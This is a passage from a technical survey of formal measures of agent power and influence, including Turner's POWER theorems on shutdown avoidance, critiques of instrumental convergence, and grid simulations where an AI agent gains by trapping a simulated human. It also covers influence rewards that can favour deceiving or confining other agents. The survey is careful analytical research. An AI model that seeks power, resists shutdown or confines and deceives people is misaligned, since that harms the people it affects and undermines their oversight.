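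In the last step, each agent uses the score to choose an action. An agent following the *egoistic* policy picks the action that leads to the state where its own empowerment is highest, while one following the *altruistic* policy does the same for the empowerment of another, designated agent. The altruistic policy raises what the other agent can do for itself, which is different from gaining influence over it. All the agents then move a little, and the calculation starts again from the new state.

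### Pendulums and flocks

The two linked pendulums in the previous section were both egoistic. Shah and colleagues also tried a mixed pair, in which the left pendulum was egoistic and the right one was altruistic towards it. The left pendulum then got upright over a much larger range of motor strengths, including some at which it could not have righted itself when both were egoistic. A stronger altruistic partner widened this range, whereas a stronger egoistic partner would have been more likely to hold the left pendulum down.

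Their other system is a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed across a flat space whose edges wrap around. It adapts a standard model by the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues, in which each agent tends to turn towards the average heading of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave each agent a sensor for its own heading and some control over how fast it turns.

Without that control, the flock soon lined up and average empowerment fell steadily. When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the flock never settled on a single heading. It formed a band across the space, with two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. In Chen and Prokopenko's magnet, by contrast, alignment raised empowerment. The difference is probably due to what the sensors measure. An atom in the magnet senses the energy of its links, but an agent in the flock senses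 its own heading, which aligned neighbours pull back towards theirs.

Shah and colleagues then had 99 members of a flock of 100 maximise the empowerment of the remaining one, the "leader", which maximised its own. The leader's empowerment rose and it moved against the flock, while the others lined up with each other and gave up their own freedom of direction. The 99 acted altruistically, but anyone who measured only the leader's empowerment would see a large gain and miss the others' loss. That loss depends on whom the agents serve, since an altruistic agent in this experiment gives no weight to itself or to anyone except the leader.

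Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner got nearly the opposite kind of flock in 2019 from a similar principle. As Shah and colleagues describe it, each agent sees its neighbours through a simple retina and tries to keep as many different future views open as possible. It counts the views it could reach by searching a tree of possible sequences from a small set of moves. For larger flocks, Charlesworth and Turner trained a neural network to approximate the count. The agents stayed together, aligned with one another and avoided collisions, although their objective included none of these behaviours.

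Both kinds of agent keep their options open, but one flock agrees on a direction and the other splits in two. Shah and colleagues emphasize the choice of sensor. An agent that seeks varied views of its neighbours has a reason to stay near them, while an agent that seeks control of its heading has a reason to avoid a consensus. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also differ in their dynamics, available moves and calculation methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect. It does show that "agents that keep their options open" is too vague a description to predict how a group will behave.

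### Equilibrium and fairness

At a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but all of them may be worse off than under some other arrangement. The two robots on the platform each have 1 bit of empowerment at their equilibrium. If A kept to the first axis and B to the second, neither would disturb the other, and each would have 1.16 bits. But either robot could then raise its own empowerment to 1.21 bits by spreading its power over both axes, and if both did so, they would be back at 1 bit each.

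An equilibrium can also be very unequal. In the original lamp example, suppose each agent chooses how often to put its switch up, and its score is the number of bits that the lamp conveys about its own switch. If A tosses a coin and B never touches its switch, A scores 1 bit and B scores 0. Neither can improve its score alone, because 1 bit is the maximum and B scores 0 whatever it does while A tosses a coin. This is therefore an equilibrium, as is the same arrangement with the roles reversed. Every equilibrium of this game leaves at least one agent with 0 bits. The equal split at 0.21 bits each is not an equilibrium, since either agent could more than double its score by tossing a coin instead.

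With a calendar, the agents can share the lamp fairly by playing A's equilibrium on some days and B's on others. But a calendar that assigns every day to A is just as stable as one that alternates, so we can't use stability to identify the fair calendar. An agent that seeks only its own empowerment also has no reason to prefer the fair one. The equilibria in Capdepuy's games gave both agents the same score, but those games are symmetric between the agents, and a game between a strong pendulum and a weak one is not.

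The equilibrium that Shah and colleagues compute has an even narrower meaning, because it holds only between trial actions, which the agents use to measure their channels and never carry out. When choosing a real move, each agent assumes that the others do nothing, so its move may not be a best response to theirs. The two streams in the flock and the dominant pendulum appeared in simulation, but nobody has shown that an agent in either case would lose by moving differently.

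### Limits of the linear approximation

The calculation also assumes that actions are small. It measures each agent's influence along the path the system follows when nobody acts, and assumes that twice the push would have twice the effect. But a pendulum swinging from hanging to upright moves a long way, and a push has a different effect at the top than at the bottom. Shah and colleagues reduce the problem by recomputing everything at each 0.01-second step, though each computation still covers the next 1.3 seconds and assumes that actions during that time change little.

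This assumption is most misleading when effects have a threshold. Suppose the workshop's shared circuit powers all the tools until the total load reaches a limit and the fuse blows. If no tools are running, a small increase in A's current has no effect on B's bench, so the linear calculation gives zero interference between the joiners, however large A's machine is. The result would include B's loss only if someone repeated the calculation after the fuse had blown.

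## Power as average success over many goals

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can select, regardless of what they are worth. Turner and colleagues base their measure, POWER (capitalized to distinguish it from the everyday word), on what outcomes are worth. It is how well an agent could expect to do from its present state if it did not yet know its goal.

A goal here is a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state. The *discount rate* γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that comes one step later counts for γ times as much. V*_R(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R would collect from state s onwards. The definition in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* is

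POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over some chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, since the weights γ + γ² + γ³ + … add up to γ/(1 − γ). If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

The discount rate γ determines how much the future counts in POWER, as the horizon does for empowerment. Suppose a robot is in a depot, where it can stay as long as it likes. It can also visit the loading bay next door, but must return after one step. Rewards for the two places are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The better of two such rewards averages 2/3, but when the bay is the better place, the robot can be there only every other step. Its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from 0.67 when γ is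 near 0 to 0.58 when γ is near 1. If the robot could also stay in the bay, its POWER would be 0.67 at any discount rate. A robot switched off for good has a POWER of 0.50, the average reward of the one state it is stuck in.

### The workshop again

For the two joiners, suppose that whatever a joiner makes stays on the bench for good, and that each joiner cares only about their own bench. Each possible outcome has a reward drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. A joiner with n possible outcomes picks the one with the highest reward. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the expected value of the highest is

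1 − ∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = n/(n + 1).

| Case | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| Harmless expansion | 0.97 | 0.80 | 1.77 |
| Partial capture | 0.97 | 0.67 | 1.64 |
| Capture | 0.97 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

A's POWER is again the same in all three cases with the machine. The sum of A's and B's POWER does better, because it falls when A takes all the current, whereas the sum in bits would rise from 4 to 5. POWER has diminishing returns, so A's 28 extra outcomes add only 0.17, and no machine could add more than 0.20, while B loses 0.30 along with its last three choices. But the sum still rises when A takes only part of the current, even though B loses half of its possible outcomes.

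These results depend on the uniform rewards. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing, as when a person is looking for one particular thing. An agent with n outcomes then has a POWER of 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.04 for 4 outcomes and 0.28 for 32. Returns diminish very slowly, so the full capture raises the sum from 0.08 to 0.29. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution. In the extreme case, if the distribution contains only the goal of being switched off, an agent that is switched off has the most POWER.

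An agent also loses little POWER from a capture it can quickly reverse. If an agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. So if B could cut off and restore the current with its own switch, losing the current would lower B's POWER by at most 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99.

### What the theorems prove

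Turner and colleagues wanted results that don't depend on picking one distribution of rewards. For every policy, they record how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after some relabelling of states, every record available from the second is also available from the first. They prove that the first state then has at least as much POWER for most reward functions. "Most" means that if the rewards in any distribution are shuffled among the states in every possible way, the first state has more POWER in at least as many shuffles as the second does. They also prove that if two actions lead to separate regions that the agent can't reach otherwise, and one region offers more options, then going there is optimal in at least as many shuffles as going to the other.

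For example, a robot might have to choose between a button that switches it off for good and one that lets it into a room with two places where it can stay. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these three outcomes, and in four of them the 3 goes to one of the places in the room. In this sense, most reward functions favour staying on.

The theorems concern one agent and its environment. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of any other agents around. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems give little support to that conjecture, and even less to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. An agent with more POWER is in a better position to achieve its goals, but those goals could be to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save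 the whales. Someone who fears disempowerment still has to show what the agent's goals are and what they would lead it to do to people. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering people can close off options because it leaves fewer agents to interact with, as it would for the joiner who needs B's grinder.

Thorstad's other objections concern how options are counted. Suppose an engineer replaces the robot's off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the robot counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland has more options than the room, so by the theorem most reward functions favour going there. If that is a good prediction, the engineer has an easy way to retire dangerous machines. But the prediction may be a bad one, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, the fact that "off" is only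 one state was never a good reason to expect the robot to resist being switched off.

Thorstad also doubts that the shuffles help predict how an agent will behave. A man who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped, but his values aren't just luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do produces many more shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more dangerous. Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI system that has learned its values from reasonably good training.

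Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper with a partial defence. He works with decision trees and arbitrary preferences over final outcomes, so he doesn't need the theorems' assumption that an agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. He concludes that power is useful for most goals in a precise sense. But he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by power without some information about its goals, so power's usefulness may predict little. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

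Thorstad's argument about values is aimed at forecasts of what AI systems will want, and it does not undermine POWER as a measure of someone's position. Dreamland, however, is a problem for the measure too. If 28 of A's 32 pieces were the same stool in slightly different shades of brown, POWER with independent rewards would count each shade as another chance at something A might badly want. Empowerment has the same fault, but POWER can be corrected by choosing a distribution that gives similar outcomes similar rewards, which requires someone to decide what counts as similar.

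### POWER in a game

B's figures in the workshop assumed that A keeps the machine running. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021) makes that kind of assumption part of its definition of power. (These are the forum names of Jacob Stavrianos, who wrote the post, and Alexander Turner.) In its example of a team project, how good a result you can get depends on whether your teammates carry out your wishes, sabotage you or pursue their own aims. Turner writes in the comments that he had first thought of power as the ability to enforce one's will against everyone else's best efforts. He and Stavrianos settled on a less pessimistic definition, which takes the others' strategies as given.

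The setting is a *Bayesian game*, which means a game in which players can be unsure of each other's goals. Each player i has a type tᵢ, which can affect what the player finds rewarding. The types come from a joint distribution that everyone knows. All the players choose an action once, independently of each other, and player i's reward depends on i's own type and on everybody's actions. A strategy gives the probabilities with which a player of each type would choose each action. If σ is the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ is the list without player i's, then

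POWER(i, σ) = E[max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here fᵢ is player i's expected reward from action aᵢ, given i's own type and averaged over the others' types and actions, and E averages over i's types. As with empowerment against a fixed policy, player i's power doesn't depend on what i actually does.

The theorem is about *constant-sum* games, where the players' rewards add up to the same number c for every combination of types and actions. In such a game,

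Σᵢ POWER(i, σ) ≥ c,

with equality if and only if σ is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others' whatever type the player turns out to have. The proof takes a few lines. A player's best action earns at least as much as the mixture of actions the player actually uses. Add this up over all the players, and total POWER is at least the total reward they actually expect, which is c. The two are equal only if nobody could have done better.

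Suppose A and B each lay down a penny, and A wins a point if the pennies match while B wins it if they differ, so c = 1. If both always play heads, each has a POWER of 1, because A wins with heads and B could win by switching to tails. The sum is 2. If A starts tossing the coin while B keeps playing heads, B can do no better than 0.5, but A could still win every time by going back to heads, so the sum is 1.5. If both toss, which is the equilibrium, each has 0.5 and the sum is 1. Playing better lowers the other player's POWER without raising one's own, because a player's POWER doesn't depend on how well that player is playing.

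midco and TurnTrout call this *power-scarcity*. As players get better, they stop leaving openings for each other, and the total shrinks towards c. Daniel Kokotajlo objected in the comments that a measure of power shouldn't give a group more of it the worse they all play, and proposed using each player's share of the total instead. Turner answered that the formal result reflects something real, because players who play better are harder to exploit. Both points seem fair, but they make the sum of POWER a poor guide to how well off a group is. In the penny game the players share one point whatever they do.

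In a two-player constant-sum game, each player gets the same expected reward at every equilibrium, which is a standard result of game theory. POWER can therefore pass from one player to the other only if the game itself changes, as when one player gets a new move. The word "scarcity" is also misleading here because it suggests that players at equilibrium are still struggling over a fixed stock. With three or more players, different equilibria can divide the total differently.

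The theorem assumes conflict by requiring that rewards always add up to c, and shows that this conflict carries over to POWER at equilibrium. It doesn't derive the conflict from a shortage of anything. The joiners' rewards don't add up to a constant, since both can end the day with the piece they most wanted, so the generator could raise their total from 1.60 to 1.77. midco and TurnTrout conjecture that scarcity fades as players' goals become more alike. They also suspect that when all players have identical rewards, each has as much POWER as if the others did exactly what that player wished. This can't be true of every equilibrium. Suppose two people each get 1 when both press a red button, 0.5 when both press a blue one, and nothing otherwise. Both pressing blue is an equilibrium where each has 0.5, but each would have 1 if the other did as they wished. Capdepuy's collaborative game also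 had poor equilibria like this.

Turner has since put a warning above his website's copy of Stavrianos's post. He calls it a misconception that reward functions specify an AI system's goals, and argues that reward in training is a signal that shapes the system without necessarily making it want reward. The theorem still holds mathematically, but it has to be about what players want, and a training signal may be a bad guide to that.

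### A simulated human and a simulated AI

Most agents who share a world have unrelated goals. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) study this case in the last of the three sets of experiments in *Instrumental convergence*. The first set had a single agent. In the other two, one agent stands for a human and another for a powerful AI, and both move around a small grid. A state is the pair of their positions, so a grid of nine cells has 81 states. Each agent's reward function gives every state a random number between 0 and 1.

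For each pair of reward functions, the simulated human learns the best policy while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of the environment. The experimenters then freeze that policy and let the AI learn the best response to it, which represents an AI that learns much faster than people do. They compute the reward each agent can expect from each state and average it over many pairs of reward functions. The AI's average is its POWER as defined for the game, given the human's policy, but the human's average is not POWER because the human's policy is no longer the best one. It measures how well a human does without adapting to the AI, and a human who adapted would do at least as well.

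The experimenters could also vary how closely the two agents' goals agreed. With probability β the agents got the same reward function, and otherwise they got independent ones, so β is also the correlation between their rewards. They then calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all the states. This is positive if the states that give one agent more POWER also tend to give the other more, and negative if they tend to give the other less.

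On the grid of nine cells, the human and the AI had identical POWER everywhere when their goals were identical. The human even did slightly better with the AI in the centre and itself in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the centre on behalf of both. When the goals were independent, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, and the human did best with itself in the centre and the AI in a corner. The correlation rose to zero only when β was about 0.2. Harris calls this pattern "instrumental misalignment by default". The 0.2 figure depends on the grid and on this way of mixing the goals, so it shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

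The next grid was a maze with 31 open cells and 961 states. The agents had independent goals in all the runs there. At first they could pass through each other and share a cell. Then the experimenters forbade both, which left 930 states and let each agent block the other.

| Correlation of POWER in the maze | Agents may overlap | Agents may not overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
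| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The ban on overlap reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Under the ban, agents in adjacent cells hamper each other, so both have less POWER in those states, which raises the correlation. For example, in one state the human was next to an AI in a corridor, and in another the AI was further away at a junction, where it had more moves. The human had more POWER in the first state when overlap was allowed (0.680 against 0.653), but more in the second when it was banned (0.651 against 0.640).

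Far-sighted agents came into sharper conflict under the ban. The maze has a dead-end corridor in one corner, and the AI had its highest POWER when the human was in that corridor and the AI was close enough to trap the human there. The human's POWER was especially low in these states. The AI's advantage appeared quite suddenly as the discount rate rose above about 0.9, which surprised the experimenters. Like the game opponents that blocked the way back from the lava, this AI gained from being able to hold someone in place. But nobody had told this AI to lower the human's score, so this is better evidence that self-interest alone can favour capture.

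### Why strangers turn into rivals

Surprisingly, agents with unrelated goals compete even when they can walk through each other. Harris and simonsdsuo give most of the explanation in a footnote. Each reward depends on both agents' positions, so whenever the AI takes a step, the human faces completely different rewards for the cells it could move to. For example, the human may badly want to be in the north corner while the AI is in the south, but have no interest in the north corner otherwise.

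The human's and the AI's goals are unrelated, but both concern the same pair of positions. The agents are like two people who each have a switch for the same lamp and unrelated wishes about it. The more freely the AI can move, the more it can steer the pair of positions towards what it wants, and the less the human can rely on plans made for an AI that moves at random.

Suppose each agent cared only about its own position, as each joiner cares only about their own bench. If the agents could overlap, each one's POWER would then depend only on where it was, and the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's across all pairs of positions would be exactly zero. So the negative figures for agents that can overlap come from how the experimenters assigned rewards. The harm from the blocked corridor doesn't depend on that choice, since an agent that can't leave a dead end is worse off whatever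 it cares about outside. It is less clear whether the AI would gain from blocking the corridor if it cared only about its own position, and the experiments don't test this.

A correlation also mixes cases that we would want to keep apart. If we treat the four rows of the workshop table as four states, the correlation between A's and B's POWER is −0.51, close to the figures from the grids, even though one of those rows is the harmless expansion. The negative correlation means that states that are good for A tend to be bad for B, but we can't tell from it whether A could have had the gain without the harm.

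Harris and simonsdsuo describe their results as existence proofs from anecdotal examples, a handful out of hundreds of runs, and say they could be wrong about how robust the misalignment is. Real rewards are often much sparser than uniform ones, and changing the policy the AI follows while the human is learning affected the results fairly strongly. The setup also favors the AI, because it learns last and the human can never respond. The experiments show that the human's and the AI's POWER can be opposed even when their goals are not, but they don't show how often this happens outside worlds built this way.

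### Must one agent's gain be another's loss?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about liberty. Hillel Steiner, in *An Essay on Rights* (1994), holds that the amount of liberty in a society is fixed, so people can redistribute it but not create or destroy it. On his view, I am unfree to do something only if another person's action makes it impossible for me. Every action requires physical things, such as tools, materials and a place to stand, so my freedom to act consists of control over those things. Only one person at a time can control a particular thing, so others lose whatever control I gain over it, and the total stays the same. Steiner calls this the law of conservation of liberty.

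In the workshop, this way of counting gives B a loss even from A's control of the generator, which B might have used before A took charge of it and now can't. This is a real loss of a kind, and the 2 bits or 0.80 that B keeps in the harmless case leave it out because they measure B's position only against what B could do the day before. But B's tools still work in the harmless case and don't work in the other, and a law that assigns a matching gain and loss to both cases doesn't help distinguish them.

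In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter agrees with Steiner that freedom should be measured by what is physically possible, but rejects the idea that its total is fixed. His measure depends on which combinations of actions a person could perform and how likely other people are to prevent them. These can change for one person without an equal and opposite change for someone else. If A locks B in the storeroom and loses the key, B loses nearly everything B could have done that day, while A gains little more than the use of B's bench. If the two keep colliding in a narrow doorway, a rule about who goes first makes more combinations of actions possible for both. Capdepuy's agents similarly gained more influence over one lamp by taking turns than by acting independently.

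Knowledge is a harder case for the conservation law than doorways are. Suppose A teaches B to make four more kinds of piece from the materials B already has. B's POWER rises from 0.80 to 0.89, A's stays at 0.80, and no object changes hands. Steiner's answer is that nobody was preventing B from making those pieces, so B was always free to make them and merely didn't know how. This saves the law by excluding ability from liberty. But POWER and empowerment both measure ability, so even if Steiner is right about liberty, it doesn't follow that either is conserved.

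A commenter on midco and TurnTrout's post had a similar doubt about power-scarcity. The commenter argued that all the moves in a game exist from the start, but in life somebody has to think of them, and an idea such as the futures contract can create options that nobody had before. The doubt is a good one, because a model with a fixed list of states and actions can't represent inventions unless its designer included them.

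Some knowledge, though, helps one agent at another's expense. Two people can use the same recipe without getting in each other's way, but if A saw B's coin before playing the penny game, A's POWER would rise from 0.5 to 1 and B's would fall from 0.5 to 0.

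## Control over other agents

A could also win the penny game without seeing B's coin, by getting B to play the side A wants. If A can steer B, it can use B's options as well as its own. Measures of such steering use the same kind of channel as empowerment, except that it runs from one agent's actions to another agent instead of back to the first.

### What B senses and what B does

*Transfer empowerment*, in the version that Guckelsberger and colleagues use, is the channel capacity from one agent's actions to another agent's later sensor readings. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (2020) uses the capacity from one agent's actions to the other agent's next action instead. Suppose A can switch a workshop radio on or off, and B can hear it. If B keeps working either way, A has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over B's sensors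 and 0 bits over B's actions. If B stops working whenever the radio is on, A has 1 bit over both.

The sensor version combines two kinds of influence, because A can change B's surroundings directly or get B to change them. The action version isolates A's influence on B's decisions, but it can miss A's capture of a resource that B needs. For example, if A's machine takes the electric current that B's tools run on, and B keeps pulling their triggers, A has made B's work impossible without changing B's actions.

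### A reward for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek influence over each other's actions. Agent k receives α times its reward from the game plus β times an influence reward,

c_k = Σ_{j≠k} D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ_ã p(a_j | ã, s_j) · p(ã | s_j) ].

Here a_k is the action that k took, s_j is what agent j can see of the state, and ã runs over all the actions k might have taken. The first distribution gives the probability of each of j's actions, given what k did. The second averages these probabilities over ã, weighted by how likely k was to take each action. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution differs from the second: D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). It is zero if j would have acted the same way whatever k did.

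Suppose A rings a bell one morning in ten, at random, and B stops for tea exactly when the bell rings. A earns log₂(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits for ringing and log₂(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits for not ringing, so rarer actions earn more. The average reward is 0.47 bits, which is the mutual information between the bell and the tea. Jaques and colleagues prove that the average reward equals the mutual information in general, so the reward amounts to effective empowerment over the other agents' actions. An agent maximizing only this reward would ring on half the mornings and average 1 bit.

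They tested the reward in two games for five agents, each of which earns 1 point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent cleans a river, and agents can't pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain, so greedy picking depletes the supply. An agent can also fire a beam that takes 50 points from anyone it hits, but it loses 1 point each time it fires.

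The influence reward had three versions. In the first, the experimenters computed an agent's influence directly from the other agents' policies. In the second, agents sent each other symbols, and the reward trained only their choice of symbols. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and estimated its influence from those predictions.

| Training | Total reward in Cleanup | Total reward in Harvest |
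|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Aversion to unequal rewards (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
| Influence, computed from policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence, from own predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version scored higher than agents trained only on their own reward. None beat the earlier method in both games, although that method requires agents to see each other's rewards and the influence reward doesn't.

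A group's total can also rise because one of its agents loses out. In some runs of Harvest, one agent never learned to pick apples, and the group did very well because fewer agents were picking. Jaques and colleagues excluded those runs. They also weighted the totals by how equally the agents shared them, and the influence agents still scored higher.

One influencer in Cleanup moved only when going for an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apples could therefore tell from the influencer's movements whether there were any. This influencer gained its influence by being informative, but the formula doesn't require influence to be gained that way.

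### Informing, coordinating and manipulating

An agent can have the same influence over another's choice whether it informs, deceives or coordinates with the other. Suppose B makes either a stool or a shelf each day, and each day's customer is equally likely to want either. If A finds out which one the customer wants and tells B, B sells every piece. If A names the wrong one and B believes A, B sells nothing, whereas guessing would have sold half. If A instead makes one of the two at random, and B sees it and makes the other, the workshop has both to offer. A's influence over B's choice is 1 bit in all three cases.

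B may learn to ignore an agent that lies to it. Jaques and colleagues point out that agents who meet repeatedly have no reason to lie, because a liar loses influence once others stop listening. They add that this may not hold for a single encounter.

In a small extra game, one agent starts trapped in a box and another can either let it out or eat apples, which never run out. Agents trained only on their own reward never opened the box. Agents trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, because releasing an agent greatly changes what it does. However, locking an agent up also greatly changes what it does. Suppose the box shuts again every night, and A decides each morning whether B spends the day inside. A's influence is greatest if A opens the box on half the mornings at random. If A has been opening it nine mornings in ten, A receives a reward of 0.15 bits for opening it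 again and 3.32 bits for leaving B inside.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others uncooperatively, and that the results may depend on the environment and on the balance between α and β. They think influence through messages avoids the first problem, because a listener can ignore a message. Only the game's own reward trains the listener's actions, so it will respond only if the message helps it earn more. They found some support for this across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, where agents influenced more by messages also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest.

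*Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a similar bonus to a team's shared reward, but bases it on an agent's effect on its teammates' next states. An agent can therefore earn the bonus by pushing a teammate aside, even if the teammate's decisions stay the same.

### Being open to influence

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, by David Abel and colleagues, deals with the receiving end. An agent's *plasticity* is the amount of influence that its observations have on its actions. If the agent makes observations o₁, o₂, … and takes actions a₁, a₂, …, its plasticity over n steps is the largest value of

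Σ_i I(o₁…o_i ; a_i | a₁…a_{i−1})

across some chosen set of environments. This is directed information, as in closed-loop empowerment, but running from observations to actions. Abel and colleagues also generalise it to any two stretches of time, so that they can measure how strongly one week's observations affect the next week's actions.

An agent has zero plasticity if it follows a fixed plan. It also has zero plasticity if its environment is completely deterministic, because its observations could not have been different. B might, for example, learn a great deal from a printed manual and still have no plasticity towards it. Abel and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by measuring the effect on an agent's memory or beliefs instead.

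Formally, agents and environments both take in a history and output a symbol, and each one's output is the other's input. The directed information from an agent's actions to its observations is therefore both the agent's empowerment and the environment's plasticity. If two people play cards and observe only each other's moves, each player's empowerment is the other's plasticity. When both policies are fixed, this quantity is effective empowerment. The equality also holds for capacities, if we measure one player's plasticity against every policy the other might follow.

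A's empowerment and B's potential plasticity are the same quantity under two names, so we can't tell from their equality whether B gains or loses from being open to influence. In the paper's example, two people play poker, and a player with more chips can make more different bets. As A wins chips from B, A's empowerment and B's potential plasticity both rise, even though B is losing.

The paper also proves a limit on an agent's combined empowerment and plasticity. Over matching stretches of time, the two add up to the mutual information between the agent's actions and its observations. For n actions and n observations, this can't exceed n times the logarithm of the number of possible actions or possible observations, whichever is smaller. (The printed formula uses a stretch's last step minus its first as its length, which gives zero for a single step and so leaves no room for influence. The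 bound holds if n counts the steps.) Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. The mouse has most to learn at one end, where the lever does nothing and the light changes at random. At the other end, the lever controls the light completely, so the mouse can't learn anything new from the light.

For two agents who observe only each other, this limits their total influence on each other. Suppose A and B each have a two-way switch that the other can see, and they take turns setting their switches, ten times each. Their combined influence is then at most 10 bits. If A sets its switch by coin toss every time and B copies the result, A has 10 bits of influence over B, and B has none over A. If they swap roles halfway through, each has roughly 5 bits.

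This limit resembles Steiner's conservation of liberty but is much weaker. Two joiners who ignore each other each have 0 bits of control over the other, and both can gain by starting to pay attention. They can raise the limit by using switches with more positions. They can also take turns, because the limit applies only within the same stretch of time.

The limit also does not apply to A and B as a pair if the world contains anything else, because A's environment then includes the timber, the machine and the generator as well as B. When A's machine runs off the generator, A's empowerment rises by 3 bits. The plasticity that matches this gain is in A's own machine and bench, so the theorem is no reason to think that B has lost anything.

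### Power as the harm another agent could do

Bits of influence leave out how much is at stake. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, define agent j's power over agent i as the reward that j could cost i by acting as badly as possible for one step:

power(i, j | s, π) = r + E[U_i(s′, π)] − min over a_j of (r_{a_j} + E[U_i(s′_{a_j}, π)]).

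Here π is the list of all agents' policies, r is agent i's immediate reward when everyone follows π, and s′ is the resulting state. U_i is i's later reward from the task. The terms marked a_j are the same quantities when agent j takes action a_j instead and everyone then follows π.

Jaques and colleagues reward agents for influencing others, whereas Li and Dennis penalise agents for exposing themselves to others' influence. Each agent maximises its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it, summed over all steps and averaged over its partners. In one of their games, a player can choose X, which earns 3, or nothing if the partner attacks, or Y, which always earns 2. The penalty reduces the value of X to 3 − 3λ, so Y is better when λ is above 1/3.

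The value 3 − 3λ is also what X would earn on average if the partner attacked with probability λ. Li and Dennis use this equivalence to prove that an equilibrium always exists under the penalty. They apply the penalty in every state, not just at the start. Otherwise an agent would stop protecting itself after the first betrayal, because it would have learned to guard against only one.

They propose two training algorithms. *Sample Based Power Regularization* (SBPR) makes an agent's partner act as harmfully as possible with probability λ at each step, and trains the agent on the results. *Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation* (PRIM) subtracts the penalty from the agent's reward at every step. To calculate the penalty, PRIM needs a simulator that can go back and try the partner's worst action.

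The main tests used a version of the video game Overcooked with two cooks. One can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. They share a pot nearby, and each has a private pot further away. The team makes 9 soups if one cook uses the shared pot and the other a private one, and 8 if both use their private pots. But the first arrangement lets one cook ruin the other's soup with a single wrong ingredient, which nobody can take out. In a second version the ingredients are chemicals, and mixing them causes an explosion that subtracts 100,000 points.

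| Version | Training | Task reward | Power over cook 1 | Power over cook 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup (λ = 0.25) | Task only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion (λ = 0.0001) | Task only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

The following results are averages over five runs. In the soup task, PRIM cut each cook's power over the other by about 60% and gave up about a tenth of the task reward. In the chemicals task, it removed nearly all the danger for the same loss of reward. SBPR did not remove the danger, probably because a harmful step that comes up once in 10,000 gives an agent few chances to learn from it.

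Li and Dennis point out that their definition oddly gives j no power over i if every one of j's actions takes 10 points from i, because j's choice makes no difference. The workshop example is similar. Suppose A runs the machine from the generator but could plug it into the shared circuit. B's expected reward is 0.80 and would fall to 0.50 if A switched, so A's power over B is 0.30. If A's policy is already to take the shared current, A can't lower B's expected reward any further, so A's power over B is 0. The measure therefore shows how exposed a team is to one member's failure, but it doesn't count a capture that has already happened. The Overcooked cooks also shared a single reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

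### Making a teammate certain

Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, try to identify helpful teammates without looking at rewards at all. Their starting point is that an agent often does better when it is sure what to do than when it has many choices open. If agent j has |A_j| possible actions, its *peakedness* in a state is

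log |A_j| − H(A_j | state),

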